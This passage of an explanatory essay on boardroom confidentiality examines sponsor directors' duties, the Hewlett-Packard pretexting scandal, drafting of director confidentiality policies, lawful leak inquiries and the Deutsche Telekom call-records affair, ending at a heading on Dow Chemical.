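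This does not give sponsors a general licence to trade. Boyd was still a fiduciary of Aytu, and federal insider trading law can apply to people who are not fiduciaries under Delaware law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks Witmer might have argued that Armistice took on Boyd's duties when it received information through him, but he apparently did not argue this directly. In a separate federal case about short-term trading profits, Armistice had successfully argued that it was itself in effect a director of Aytu, through Boyd, and so qualified for an exemption. Because the two laws apply different tests, Armistice could protect its profits by being treated as a director in the federal case and as an outsider under Delaware law.

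### Sponsors that compete

Porsche invested $2.9 million in Zync, a start-up that made entertainment software for cars, and received a contractual right to choose one of Zync's three directors. It chose an employee, Christian Knörle. Zync later sued Porsche and Knörle. According to its complaint, Knörle pressed the founder, Rana Sobhany, in the spring of 2022 for Zync's draft contract with Mercedes, saying it would help start a loan from Porsche. She sent two drafts and stressed that they were highly confidential. He then asked for the final contract and for internal data belonging to Porsche's competitors, and she sent both. Porsche responded with tougher terms, including a second board seat, and the loan never came. Knörle also refused to approve two outside investments without Porsche's permission. Zync ran out of money and shut down.

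Laster (2026), in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A*, refused to dismiss the claims that Knörle had been disloyal and that Porsche had knowingly helped him. He had to assume that Zync's account was true, and a trial could still show otherwise.

Porsche had the kind of contractual right that let Moore into the circle of confidentiality, yet Laster thought Knörle might have acted disloyally by obtaining the Mercedes contract for Porsche. This suggests that a sponsor may use its right to information to watch over its investment, but may not use the company's secrets against the company. Dubin, an expert witness in venture capital disputes, also thinks that ordinary reporting to investors is not the problem, and that the risk comes when a sponsor uses its director to take confidential information or business opportunities.

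Laster also wrote that Knörle, as Porsche's employee, owed Porsche fiduciary duties. This seems to conflict with the Illumina decision, in which being an Icahn employee did not allow Teno to share anything. The two rulings can be reconciled, because Teno worked for a different company from the funds that sued, and because owing an employer a conflicting duty does not permit a director to tell it secrets. But the next activist's lawyers will surely try to cite Laster's ruling against the Illumina decision.

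How far the sponsor directs its employee also matters. *Court of Chancery Confirms Common Law Standards for Actual Control* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that in the Armistice case, passive awareness of information was not enough to show that the fund had knowingly taken part in a breach. Porsche, by contrast, allegedly gave instructions.

### Whether sponsors should hear what the board hears

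An investor that may have to put more money into a company needs to know whether the company is about to run out of cash. It may also know more about the industry than the other directors, but it cannot help if nobody tells it anything. Laster and Zeberkiewicz add that under a complete ban on sharing information, directors who also manage funds would breach their duty to the company if they told the fund something important, and might breach their duty to the fund if they kept quiet.

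Nathan and colleagues reject a further argument, that the investor could have joined the board in person and would then have known everything anyway. An investor who stays off the board has not accepted a director's duties, and most sponsors today are firms with many people, any of whom could pass the information on. They describe a Delaware case in which a director of a private company told his sponsor that several other shareholders wanted to sell. Although no reporter or competitor learned anything, the sponsor used the information to buy those shares and gain control of the company, and the court found that the director had breached his duties.

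Nathan and colleagues also expect reports to a sponsor to have the chilling effect that Katz fears from press leaks, even if the sponsor never misuses the information. They have no more data to support this than he does.

This disagreement would be much smaller if boards treated different kinds of information differently. A fund deciding whether to invest again needs the cash forecast, but it rarely needs to know which director accused the chief executive of lying, or enough about the company's product to copy it. Nathan and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which directors may share confidential information with a sponsor only if the law requires it or the board authorises it. A board could still approve regular financial reports under this rule while keeping its debates and trade secrets private.

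### What a confidentiality agreement adds

After the Armistice decision, a company cannot assume that a sponsor itself owes it any duty. A confidentiality agreement creates a contractual duty, so if the sponsor breaks the agreement, the company can sue it for breach of contract without having to show that it was a fiduciary or helped the director to be disloyal. The agreement can specify who at the sponsor may see information, such as Ackman's analysts in the J.C. Penney case, and can limit what they do with it.

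An agreement can also keep legal advice away from the sponsor. Troutman Pepper's *Preserving the Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege as Against Investors* (2023) explains that the parties can agree to let the company assert its privilege against a director and the investor that appointed him or her. Without such a term, the company may face an opponent entitled to read its lawyers' emails, as FairXchange did.

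A company is better off with the sponsor's own signature than relying on the director's. In the form he completed for Illumina, Teno agreed to the company's policies for himself and on behalf of anyone who had nominated him. This helped to show that Teno should have kept quiet, but it is less clear that a form completed by his employee could bind Icahn, and a promise signed by Icahn himself would have left much less to dispute.

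A signed promise also makes insider trading law easier to apply, because under a federal rule, agreeing to keep information confidential can create the duty that makes trading on it illegal. It is still unsettled whether the same promise would make the sponsor a fiduciary under *Brophy*, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and damages for breach of contract might differ from the trading profits a company can recover under *Brophy*.

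No agreement can stop directors from being influenced by what they know, though. Suppose a frontier AI company gave a board seat to an investor that was also developing its own models. A contract could forbid the director to pass on test results and require the investor to keep its own researchers away from the board papers. But a director who also helped run the investor's AI research would know which of the company's methods had worked when deciding what the investor should try next, and the company would find it very hard to prove that this knowledge had affected the decision. The company would do better to insist on a director who has no part in that research.

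## The Hewlett-Packard leak investigation of 2005 and 2006

Unlike Illumina and Shocking Technologies, Hewlett-Packard (HP) did not know the source of its leaks, so it ran two secret inquiries to find out who was talking to reporters about its board. The second identified a director, but by the end of September 2006 three directors and three senior employees had left over the affair. A few days later, California charged five people with crimes.

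Much of the evidence is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the record of a hearing on 28 September 2006. Ten witnesses refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and the four who testified were defending their own conduct or their employer's. Members of Congress also read out many of HP's internal emails, which are often better evidence than the testimony because their writers did not expect to have to explain them in public.

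### The leaks of 2005 and the first inquiry

In January 2005 the Wall Street Journal reported that HP's directors were considering giving some of the duties of Carly Fiorina, the chairman and chief executive, to other managers. Fiorina and a board committee asked Larry Sonsini, an outside lawyer for HP, what to do. He questioned each director, reminded them of their duty of confidentiality and gave the board a frank assessment of how well it was working. He did not find the leaker. George Keyworth, a physicist and longtime director, was among those who denied being the source. Sonsini came to think that the leak was a symptom of a bigger problem on the board.

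In February the board dismissed Fiorina and made Patricia Dunn its non-executive chairman. Dunn, who came from the investment business, had been a director since 1998. She ran board meetings but had no office or staff at HP, and the chief executive did not report to her. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that seven of nine directors had asked her privately to deal with the leaks, and that only the search for a new chief executive was more urgent. Keyworth was not one of the seven. The board never voted to start an investigation.

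Dunn went to Bob Wayman, the finance chief and interim chief executive. He referred her to HP's head of global security, who referred her to Ronald DeLia, a private investigator in Boston. DeLia's firm, Security Outsourcing Solutions, had worked for HP for about eight years. Dunn was on holiday in Kona, Hawaii, when DeLia asked for a project name, so they chose Kona. In April she emailed DeLia the phone numbers of everyone who had attended a meeting described in a news article.

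The first inquiry ran from April to August 2005 and failed to identify anyone. It already involved pretexting, which means obtaining someone's private records by pretending to be that person or someone else entitled to them. On 15 June, HP's general counsel (its chief lawyer), Ann Baskins, took handwritten notes of a discussion about getting call records from phone companies, and the notes included the word "pretext". She wrote them seven months before HP began a second inquiry under her supervision, and more than a year before the scandal became public. In July, DeLia's firm ordered the phone records of Robert Knowling, a director, through another company.

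### What leaked in January 2006

On 23 January 2006 the technology news site CNET published an article by Dawn Kawamoto about HP's long-term strategy. The article followed a planning meeting of directors and executives near Palm Springs. An unnamed source had told Kawamoto how tired everyone was after the evening's lectures.

Dunn testified that other leaks that month were more serious. They concerned CSC, a listed computer services company that HP was reportedly interested in buying, and she said they "may" have moved CSC's share price by as much as 8%. If so, anyone who traded on the news before publication might have broken insider trading law. But she did not explain how she had separated the leaks' effect from other reasons for the price to move, and she did not tell the hearing who had leaked the news.

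According to Dunn, the investigators found ten unauthorised disclosures over a couple of years and traced seven to Keyworth, who later confessed to them. Publicly, Keyworth acknowledged only talking to Kawamoto. When he left the board in September, he said he had revealed nothing confidential or damaging, and that HP's press office had often asked him to speak to reporters. HP replied that he had been trying to help the company but had not cleared this conversation with it. The conversation was therefore probably a mild board leak.

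People at HP disagreed about how much the leaks mattered. Mark Hurd, who became chief executive in April 2005, called leaks unacceptable but said they had not been his top priority. Dunn was troubled that they kept happening and that nobody admitted to them. She also knew that the board was deeply divided, and every new article gave directors another reason to suspect each other.

### The second inquiry

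Dunn and Hurd agreed that HP should investigate again. Dunn recommended an outside investigations firm such as Kroll. She testified that Baskins felt strongly that HP should instead use Kevin Hunsaker, an HP lawyer who reported to Baskins and was responsible for business ethics. Joe Barton, the committee's chairman, understood that HP had put a lawyer in charge so it could treat the inquiry as privileged. Hunsaker brought back DeLia and worked with Anthony Gentilucci, who managed HP's investigations worldwide, and two security employees, Vincent Nye and Fred Adler.

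The people who obtained the phone records were several steps away from HP, which had a contract only with DeLia's firm. That firm placed orders with Action Research Group in Florida, which bought records from freelance investigators. One of them, Bryan Wagner, emailed the company call records for Keyworth's home and his wife's mobile phone. Another supplied records of a month of Kawamoto's calls.

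Hurd apologised at the hearing to nine journalists, two HP employees and seven current or former directors, including Dunn, and to members of their families. He said investigators had used pretexting to get information about their phone calls. Most of these people had leaked nothing, and the journalists owed HP no duty of confidentiality.

The team also watched Keyworth and his wife, and planned to search suspects' rubbish. The investigators' presentation for Dunn on 2 February listed a study of whether they could place undercover clerical workers in the San Francisco offices of CNET and the Wall Street Journal. Dunn told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she did not believe she had seen that page, and that she had concentrated on the pages about who the leaker might be.

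By the time of that presentation, the investigators had begun writing to Kawamoto from an untraceable email account, posing as an invented HP employee called Jacob. Later that month they prepared a made-up tip for her about the company's data centres. They attached a file that would signal when someone opened it and hoped she would send it to Keyworth, but the trick failed. Dunn had called the email "very clever" and asked the team to get Hurd's approval. She told the hearing she regretted the remark. Hurd remembered approving the false story but not the tracking file.

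### Who said it was legal

On 28 January Hunsaker asked Adler whether there was a lawful way to get the text messages of Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board, or whether they were "the same as cell phone records". Adler, who had spent 28 years at California's Department of Justice, replied 13 minutes later that HP could not legally obtain such records unless it paid the bill or had the customer's consent.

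Two days later, Hunsaker asked Gentilucci how DeLia was getting phone records. Gentilucci replied that investigators used a ruse on phone company staff and called the method "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker wrote back, "I shouldn't have asked."

On 7 February Nye told Gentilucci that the method was unethical and probably illegal, and asked him to stop it. Adler and Nye also complained to Adler's manager, who raised the matter with Gentilucci and Hunsaker. The reply was that at least two lawyers had reviewed the methods and found them legal. Adler understood that one was Hunsaker, who was running the inquiry, and that the other was an outside lawyer whose name he did not know.

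Sonsini later learned that HP had relied on DeLia's own lawyer, John Kiernan, for assurance that the contractor was obeying the law. Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said that Kiernan's was the only legal opinion the committee had found, and that a law clerk had apparently written it. Dunn said there was a second memo, which HP had not produced, so the company may have had better legal advice than Kiernan's.

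Hunsaker passed this assurance on to Dunn, Baskins and Hurd in a draft report dated 10 March, which described the methods as lawful. Hurd did not read the report, which arrived on the day of HP's shareholder meeting, and he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that this was "not my finest hour". Sonsini received the report in April and noticed a footnote that described the way of obtaining phone records as lawful and common among law firms. He asked Baskins whether HP had researched the law and taken advice, and she assured him that it had. His own task at that point was to advise on what to do about Keyworth.

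Each person could honestly say that a lawyer had approved the inquiry, but no independent lawyer had checked how the freelancers were getting the records. Hunsaker and Baskins had a stake in the inquiry, Kiernan worked for the contractor, and Sonsini was repeating what Baskins had told him.

### The board meeting of 18 May 2006

By April the investigators had tentatively concluded that Keyworth was a source for the CNET article. Dunn consulted Hurd, Baskins, Sonsini and Robert Ryan, who chaired the audit committee, and decided to take the findings to the whole board. Perkins, who chaired the nominating and governance committee, believed that he and Dunn had agreed to speak to the leaker privately, get a promise that it would not happen again, and tell the other directors, without naming anyone, that the matter was closed. Dunn said they had made no such agreement.

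The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2007) gives the fullest official account of the meeting. All but one director attended. Ryan presented the findings, and after some discussion Keyworth was identified as the leaker. He explained what he had done and left the room so the others could talk.

Perkins said repeatedly that someone should have dealt with Keyworth "off-line" instead of exposing him in front of everyone. He also thought it unwise to ask a director who had done so much for HP to resign over a fairly minor offence. The others outvoted him in a secret written ballot and asked Keyworth to resign. Perkins objected again, resigned and left about an hour and a half after the meeting began. Keyworth refused to resign, and the other directors had no power to dismiss him.

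Perkins's plan would have spared Keyworth some humiliation and might have kept Perkins on the board. But most of the directors had asked for the inquiry, and under this plan they would never have learned its result. Two people would have decided how to treat a breach of the whole board's rules, and one of them was Perkins, whom Dunn described as Keyworth's friend and ally.

### How the methods became public

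In June Perkins asked Sonsini to look into the secret inquiry and said his own lawyer thought it was illegal. Sonsini asked HP's legal department how to answer. On 28 June he told Perkins that the investigators had obtained phone information by pretexting, and that the process appeared to have been "well done and within legal limits".

Sonsini told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that his email was not a legal opinion. He said he had only passed on what Baskins and Hunsaker had told him, and that he did not know at the time what pretexting was. Some of what they had told him turned out to be wrong. The email named its sources, but a reader could easily have taken it as the judgment of one of Silicon Valley's most prominent lawyers, and the press later reported it that way.

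Perkins kept pressing. Hurd said he first saw a clear sign of wrongdoing in a letter from a phone company explaining what had happened. In August the board asked Sonsini's firm, Wilson Sonsini, to investigate. The firm was an awkward choice because Sonsini had already reassured Perkins about the leak inquiry and reviewed HP's announcement of Perkins's resignation. The firm advised that pretexting for phone records was "not generally unlawful", but could not confirm that HP's investigators had stayed within the law.

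Newsweek published the story on 5 September, and HP disclosed the inquiry to investors the next day. Keyworth resigned on 12 September, and HP announced that Hurd would replace Dunn as chairman in January. The bad press continued, so the board asked Dunn to leave at once, and she resigned on 22 September. Baskins resigned hours before the hearing on 28 September and then refused to answer questions. Hunsaker and Gentilucci left HP the same week.

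### What HP should have said about Perkins

A listed American company uses Form 8-K to tell investors about important events, including the departure of a director. In 2006, Item 5.02(a) of the form applied when a director resigned because of a disagreement, known to an executive officer, about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company had to describe the disagreement briefly and give the director a copy of the disclosure by the day it filed the form. The director could respond by letter, which the company had to file within two business days of receiving it. Item 5.02(b) covered resignations without such a disagreement, and the company did not have to give a reason for them.

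On 22 May HP reported Perkins's resignation under Item 5.02(b) and attached a press release in which Hurd thanked him for his service. Baskins and outside lawyers had advised that Perkins disagreed with Dunn, not with the company. Sonsini testified that before the filing he had asked Perkins, almost in the words of the form, whether he had any disagreement with HP over its operations, policies or practices, and that Perkins had said no.

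The SEC found that Perkins had resigned over the decisions to present the findings to the full board and to ask Keyworth to resign. Both concerned HP's governance and its policies for handling sensitive information, so they fell under Item 5.02(a). HP's reading was especially weak for the decision on Keyworth, because a majority of the board had voted for it. Hurd and Baskins had watched Perkins object, and the minutes recorded his objections to the process. The SEC did not have to show that HP had meant to deceive anyone.

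SEC official Marc Fagel said in the settlement announcement of 23 May 2007 that HP had viewed the matter as a personal dispute and chosen to stay silent (SEC, 2007). The rule would have little effect if companies could do that, since almost any boardroom disagreement can be described as a clash of personalities. HP neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid no fine and agreed only to an order not to break the reporting rules again.

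Perkins later said publicly that he had resigned in protest at the investigators' methods. The SEC did not list those methods among his reasons, and Dunn testified that nobody had raised them at the meeting. Sonsini said he was the first to tell Perkins about the pretexting, in the email of 28 June. If so, Perkins cannot have resigned over it six weeks earlier, although he may have disliked the secret inquiry more generally. He still deserves much of the credit for exposing what the investigators had done.

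### Charges, a settlement and a new law

On 4 October 2006 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia, Wagner and Matthew DePante of Action Research Group. Each faced four felony counts: conspiracy, fraudulent use of wire communications, taking computer data and misusing personal identifying information.

A judge dismissed the case against Dunn on 14 March 2007. Hunsaker, DeLia and DePante pleaded no contest to the wire fraud count, neither disputing the charge nor admitting guilt. The court agreed to dismiss their cases once they had each done 96 hours of community service. It also dismissed the state case against Wagner, the freelancer at the far end of the chain, who had pleaded guilty to federal charges of conspiracy and identity theft. In December 2012 he became the only one of the five to receive a prison sentence, which was three months. DePante also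 pleaded guilty to a federal charge and received probation.

HP settled with California in December 2006 for $14.5 million. The settlement put $13.5 million into a fund for prosecuting privacy and piracy cases, and the rest covered penalties and the state's costs. HP's revenue that year was about $92 billion, so the settlement equaled less than an hour and a half of revenue.

The other terms of the settlement governed how HP ran investigations for five years. HP had to give its chief ethics officer more authority over investigations and appoint an independent director to oversee its compliance with the law and its own ethical standards. It also had to improve its training and set rules of conduct for outside investigators. These terms addressed a weakness in HP's oversight, since Hurd had told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the company's ethics officer reported to a group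 inside the marketing department.

In January 2007 President Bush signed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which made it a federal crime, normally punishable by up to ten years in prison, to obtain confidential phone records by deception. The House of Representatives had already passed the bill when the HP story broke, and the scandal helped it through the Senate. The act also covers people who buy or receive such records when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained them by fraud, so a company can be liable even if a subcontractor made the calls.

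### Why nobody stopped it

Before 2007, a federal statute specifically banned pretexting for financial records but not for phone records, and Sonsini said the law was less clear than it should have been. But California already made it a crime to use false pretences to get customer or billing records from a public utility, which Whitfield said included phone companies. The Federal Trade Commission had also sued people who sold phone records, treating the practice as unfair or deceptive. When Wilson Sonsini finally studied the question in August 2006, it concluded that HP's investigators might well have broken the California law.

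A company that finds the law unclear can ask an independent expert before it acts. HP's lawyers had three chances to do so within about ten days, when Adler, Gentilucci and Nye each described the method as illegal or close to it. Hunsaker carried on after these warnings. The uncertainty about the law doesn't explain that decision, though it may help to explain the light sentences.

Reliance on advisers explains more. Directors cannot check everything themselves, and Delaware law generally protects those who rely in good faith on officers and experts they have reason to trust. At HP, though, Dunn relied on Baskins, who relied on Hunsaker, who relied at least partly on DeLia's lawyer. Hurd told the hearing that a chief executive could not be "the backstop for every process" in a company of 151,000 people. That is true, but very few investigations at HP can have involved spying on its own directors,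 so he could have given this one closer attention.

The divisions on the board made matters worse. Directors who trusted each other might have discussed the CNET article openly and settled the matter quickly. At HP every director was a suspect, including Dunn, and the investigators told her that the inquiry would be worthless if its targets knew how it worked. She therefore told the board that an investigation was under way but not what it involved. This was a reasonable way to keep information from a leaker, but it also prevented any director from objecting to the methods. An inquiry into the whole board needed a supervisor from outside both the board and the investigating team, and HP had none.

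### How much was Dunn's fault?

Dunn had a better defence than the angrier members of Congress allowed. Most of her fellow directors had asked her to find the leaker. She had recommended hiring an outside firm but lost that argument to HP's chief lawyer. She asked several times whether the inquiry was legal, and Hunsaker told her in his report that it was. She said she had never heard of Nye's and Adler's doubts, and no witness contradicted her. Pretexting may also have been a long-standing practice at HP, since Nye had told Adler he had complained about it in earlier investigations.

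Dunn's claim that she did not know about the deception is harder to assess. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that until the summer of 2006 she had not understood that investigators were impersonating people, and had believed that phone records were publicly available. DeLia told Wilson Sonsini that he had "no doubt" he had discussed impersonation with her in 2005. According to the firm's notes of its interview with Dunn, she also thought someone had probably told her about false pretences. She disputed the notes, which were not a transcript and which she had never had a chance to correct.

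None of these sources is neutral. DeLia had an obvious interest in saying that his client knew, and Wilson Sonsini's chairman had his own part in the affair to defend. But even Dunn's own account weakens her case. She knew by June 2005 that the investigators were using her colleagues' phone records, and she apparently never found out how they got them. She also knew that the team planned to deceive a reporter with the Jacob email. The plan worried her, but she left the decision to Hurd. When asked at the hearing, she said she did not accept personal responsibility for what had happened.

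Some people believe that HP made Dunn a scapegoat, and a comparison with her colleagues supports them. Baskins had written notes about pretexting in 2005 and supervised the man who ran the second inquiry, but California did not charge her. Edward Markey, a member of the committee, said she left HP with a package worth more than $3.6 million. Hurd, who approved a false email to a reporter and did not read the report on the inquiry, became chairman. Dunn testified that her fellow directors had backed her unanimously until the press coverage became too intense. She then lost her position and faced four felony charges, which the judge dismissed. Baskins and Hurd deserved more of the blame than they received, but Dunn had started the inquiry and was in a good position to insist on knowing how it worked.

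### What if someone had simply asked Keyworth?

When the board confronted Keyworth on 18 May, he reportedly said that he would have told his colleagues everything if they had just asked. But Sonsini had asked him early in 2005, and Keyworth had denied being the leaker, so Dunn had reason to doubt that asking again would work.

The question would have been easier to answer in January 2006, though. Sonsini had asked every director about leaks when the board was about to dismiss its chief executive. After the CNET article, Dunn or Ryan could have asked Keyworth about a single, fairly harmless story, and he believed he had a good excuse for talking to the reporter. He did explain himself when the board put the findings to him. If he had done so in January, HP would have had no reason to get his wife's phone records or send Kawamoto a fake tip.

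He might also have lied, and asking him would have warned him to be more careful. HP could still have searched the emails and phone records on its own systems, which its staff had agreed to let it examine, but it might never have proved who the leaker was.

That would have been a smaller loss than it seems. On 18 May the directors had their proof, but the only thing they could do immediately was ask Keyworth to leave. He refused and stayed on the board for almost four more months, until the investigators' methods had become a much bigger story than anything he had told CNET.

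## Policies, leak inquiries and sanctions

A board can do more before a leak than HP's board could do after one, because it can write rules, get new directors to accept them and control who sees its papers.

### What a confidentiality policy contains

Lawyers who draft these policies want a broad definition of confidential information. Disney's *Code of Business Conduct and Ethics for Directors* covers "all non-public information entrusted to or obtained by a Director" because of the director's position. Its examples include research, marketing and possible mergers. Akin Gump's *Address Boardroom Confidentiality* (2014) recommends that the definition expressly include board discussions, relations between directors and information about staff.

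A clear definition of confidential information can prevent leaks by directors who do not realise that they are leaking. Keyworth insisted that he had told CNET nothing confidential, and a rule that explicitly covered conversations at planning meetings would have undermined that excuse. It would not have stopped Gupta, who had no reason to think Goldman's losses were public. But if the definition covers every unpublished remark, most directors will break the rule at some point, and a majority could then choose to enforce it only against a colleague they dislike.

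Policies usually restrict how directors use information as well as whom they tell. The 2025 edition of Disney's code bars directors from exploiting opportunities they discover through company information, whether for themselves or for outsiders. Practical Law gives the example of Hollinger International, whose controlling shareholder sat on its board while it was considering a restructuring. He used what he learned there to negotiate a secret sale of his own holding company, which thwarted the restructuring. A clause restricting use will seldom prevent such misuse, because other directors cannot see what a colleague does with his knowledge, but it helps the company afterwards if the director argues that he never disclosed anything.

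The clause on sponsors may prevent more leaks than any other, because constituent directors often think that reporting back is part of their job, and under Delaware's default rules some of them are right. Companies disagree on whether to allow it. Rallis' *Terms and conditions appointment independent directors* (2019), from an Indian company, forbids disclosure to shareholders, the media or the financial community unless the board specifically authorises it. PGC's *Use and Disclose of Company Information by Directors*, from New Zealand, lets directors inform the person whose interests they represent unless the board prohibits it, provided that the recipient's name goes into a register. After a leak, the company then knows who had the information, though the register cannot stop a sponsor from misusing it. Practical Law describes a compromise, in which the sponsor first signs an agreement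 to use the information only for evaluating its investment.

Disney's directors must keep its secrets "either during or after" their service, and Rallis has a similar rule. A company can't remove a former director from the board, so this clause mainly helps if the company is willing to sue. General Motors sued in 2020, alleging that a former director had leaked what he learned on its board to a rival carmaker. The next year a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case. Ending directors' access to board papers on their last day prevents leaks better, though they can still leak what they remember.

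Requiring directors to notify the company before a compelled disclosure gives its lawyers a chance to stop a nervous director from handing over far more than the law requires. The requirement does not prevent leaks, because a director who obeys a subpoena is not leaking.

Directors should also accept the policy before they join the board. Katz advises chairmen to give it to candidates before nomination, or to constituent directors before they begin serving. Some companies' bylaws (internal rules that bind directors and shareholders) require anyone a shareholder nominates to agree in writing to follow the policy. Acceptance makes it hard to plead ignorance later, as Teno's agreement to Illumina's code of conduct did. Asking for agreement may also prevent a leak, because a candidate's refusal to sign warns the board and the shareholders. Stokdyk, Trotter and Zaheer write in *Maintaining Director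 Confidentiality* that individual confidentiality agreements are considerably less common than general policies.

Practical Law also says that directors should refer reporters to a designated person, and that a director with permission to speak should use approved talking points and bring a second company representative. Such a rule might well have prevented Keyworth's conversation with Kawamoto, since by his own account he was used to speaking to reporters at HP's request.

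None of these clauses would have stopped Ackman, who published his letters openly. Both Practical Law and Stokdyk et al. suggest that directors who can argue freely in the boardroom are less likely to complain outside it. Neither offers data, but a chairman loses little by allowing such argument.

### Controlling the papers

Most large companies now distribute board papers through a board portal, a secure website or app that only directors and a few others can open. The company can limit printing, stop directors from saving files to their own computers and remove a paper after the meeting. The portal's log records who opened each document and when. This helps trace a leak if someone opened a paper they had no reason to read, or downloaded hundreds of files the night before resigning, but it is much less useful when the leak comes from an ordinary board paper, which every director was supposed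 to open.

Individually marked copies can narrow the search. The simplest kind has the reader's name printed across each page, which discourages forwarding. Investigators can also hide small differences in spacing or punctuation, so that a photographed page identifies the copy it came from. They should not vary the wording or the figures, because directors need to vote on the same text. Marking only works if the leaker passes on the document or quotes it closely, and Gupta and Keyworth leaked by talking. A marked page shows whose copy got out, but an assistant or a member of the director's family may have taken it.

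Email is harder to control because many outside directors have jobs at other companies and use those companies' accounts. Practical Law gives the example of SoftBank, an investor in the office-rental company WeWork. Some SoftBank executives had discussed its legal affairs from their work accounts at Sprint, a phone company. In 2020, in litigation over WeWork, the Court of Chancery held that SoftBank could not keep those emails privileged, partly because Sprint's rules gave its employees no expectation of privacy. *Corporate Governance Field Guide* (Crispin, 2026) recommends that directors use the portal or company-hosted email, or failing that a secure personal account reserved for board work, and avoid texts and chats. Company accounts also help after a leak, because the company can usually search them lawfully but has no right to search a director's private inbox.

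Crispin and Practical Law also tell directors to discard their printed papers and personal notes after each meeting, so that there are fewer copies to leak. This also protects companies in lawsuits, because the approved minutes become the only written record. A director who warned the board about a danger may later have only those minutes to prove it, and should at least ask that they record the warning. Nobody should destroy notes once a lawsuit or an investigation is likely.

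Assistants and advisers get less attention, although a busy director's assistant often reads the director's mail and arranges calls. Gupta's assistant connected him to Rajaratnam, presumably without knowing why the call was urgent. A company can give each assistant a separate login that shows meeting dates but not papers, and require directors to ask before showing anything to a personal lawyer or consultant. If directors share their own passwords instead, the portal's log will record the wrong person.

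### How to run a lawful inquiry

The board should first decide whether the leak is worth investigating. Stokdyk and colleagues recommend prompt action on every leak, however insignificant, while Katz's first principle is to avoid making the publicity worse. A board can do both by responding to a small leak with a small step, such as a reminder from the chairman. A leak that moved the share price or exposed a trade secret justifies a proper inquiry.

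The board or a committee of outside directors should authorize a leak inquiry by vote and set out the permitted methods in a written mandate. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Any director who had the information could be the source, and a chief executive embarrassed by the leak may be too eager to find a culprit. The company's chief lawyer usually reports to the chief executive, and its regular law firm wants more work from both. It is safer to hire a law firm that does no other work for the company and have it report to a director who did not have the leaked information. If every director had it, two from opposing factions could supervise the inquiry together. They would agree less often, but neither could easily turn the inquiry against the other's allies.

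The investigators then compare the published story with the board papers and list everyone who had the information. The list will often include executives, bankers, lawyers and public relations advisers, so the leak may not have come from a director. The investigators should ask everyone on the list the same direct question about the story before searching their emails. Some people will lie, but a director who was merely careless may admit it, which can end the inquiry.

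The investigators then hold longer interviews, asking whom each person spoke to, who else sees their papers and whether they know the reporter. A lawyer who conducts these interviews should explain that the client is the company, not the director, and that the company may disclose the answers. The investigators also need to watch for signs that the person they are looking for is a whistleblower, because trying to identify someone who may have gone to a regulator could be illegal.

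Only then should they review the company's own systems, such as the portal's log, company email and the bills for company phones. Even this review needs local legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *Criminal Law Risks Of Monitoring Employee E-mails And Phone Calls In Germany* (2011) warned that most companies thought about data protection but often overlooked the German law on telecommunications secrecy. Investigators should not access private phones, personal accounts or reporters' records unless the owner consents or a court orders disclosure. Contractors should have to follow the same rules and get permission before hiring anyone else. When the investigators have finished, the suspect should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it before the board decides anything.

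Evidence of who leaked will usually be weak. Many leaks are conversations, and a phone record shows that two people spoke but not what they said. Reporters rarely name their sources, and the law often protects them from having to. Prosecutors in the Galleon case had wiretaps and subpoena power, which companies don't have. A company that sues can demand documents and testimony, but by then it has usually accused someone in public. Without a confession, honest investigators will often conclude that any of several people could have been the source, and the board should be prepared to close the inquiry without identifying the leaker.

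### Deutsche Telekom

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest phone company, was looking for a leaker at the same time as HP and already had the phone records it wanted. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2012), described the events in its ruling on a former security manager's appeal. On 20 January 2005 the business magazine Capital published details of the company's medium-term plan, which only the management and supervisory boards had known until then. The chief executive, Kai-Uwe Ricke, ordered the security department to find the source and prevent further leaks, but did not say how.

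The manager, whom the German press called Klaus T., was standing in for his sick boss when Ricke gave this order. Klaus T. hired one firm to analyse press coverage and another to investigate, and by June he suspected a member of the supervisory board. Top management responded that this suspicion would need evidence that could stand up in court. He then had colleagues collect call records, which he knew was a crime, and falsely told them that Ricke had ordered it.

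For several months they collected the mobile phone records of two supervisory board members and two journalists. The system also began recording the connections of people on Deutsche Telekom's network who had called them. In September 2005 the records showed a call between the suspect and one of the journalists, and Klaus T. considered the source identified. But he kept monitoring landlines, and in 2006 he added three more journalists so that he could trace future leaks quickly. He stopped in June 2006. The BGH still called the suspect only the "supposed" informant, because a call proves only that two people were in contact.

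The firm that analysed the call records charged Deutsche Telekom about €693,000 in two bills, which gave lump sums and did not mention call records. Klaus T. had his own investigations budget and approved the bills himself. Most of the money apparently paid for lawful analysis of press articles, but if someone outside the inquiry had needed to approve the bills, they might have asked what the rest was for.

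The company, by then under a new chief executive, filed a criminal complaint in mid-May 2008, and the affair became public later that month. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Public prosecutor's office informs targets in spying scandal* (2008), the company gave prosecutors all the call data it still had because privacy law did not allow it to identify whose numbers they were. The victims apparently included employee representatives on the supervisory board, members of works councils (elected bodies that represent employees), other staff and journalists. Spying on the employee representatives also threatened their role in supervising management.

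Klaus T. admitted collecting data on 40 people, according to Deutsche Welle (2010), and received three and a half years in prison. The sentence was much harsher than any in the HP case, but it also covered fraud and embezzlement. He had obtained €175,000 from the company with false stories about security operations and spent most of it on himself. The BGH upheld the sentence.

Prosecutors dropped their cases against Ricke and the former supervisory board chairman, Klaus Zumwinkel, for lack of evidence. Deutsche Welle's *Former Telekom Bosses Implicated in Spy Scandal* (2008) reported that both had denied involvement. Klaus T. said his superiors had "never questioned" his actions. Even if his superiors knew nothing about the call records, they had asked for courtroom proof of what was probably a private conversation, and they should have asked how he planned to get it. Deutsche Telekom could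 have gone to the prosecutors in 2005, as it did three years later. A judge might have refused to order the release of phone records over a magazine article, but a refusal would have been a good sign that the company should not collect them either.

### Dow Chemical

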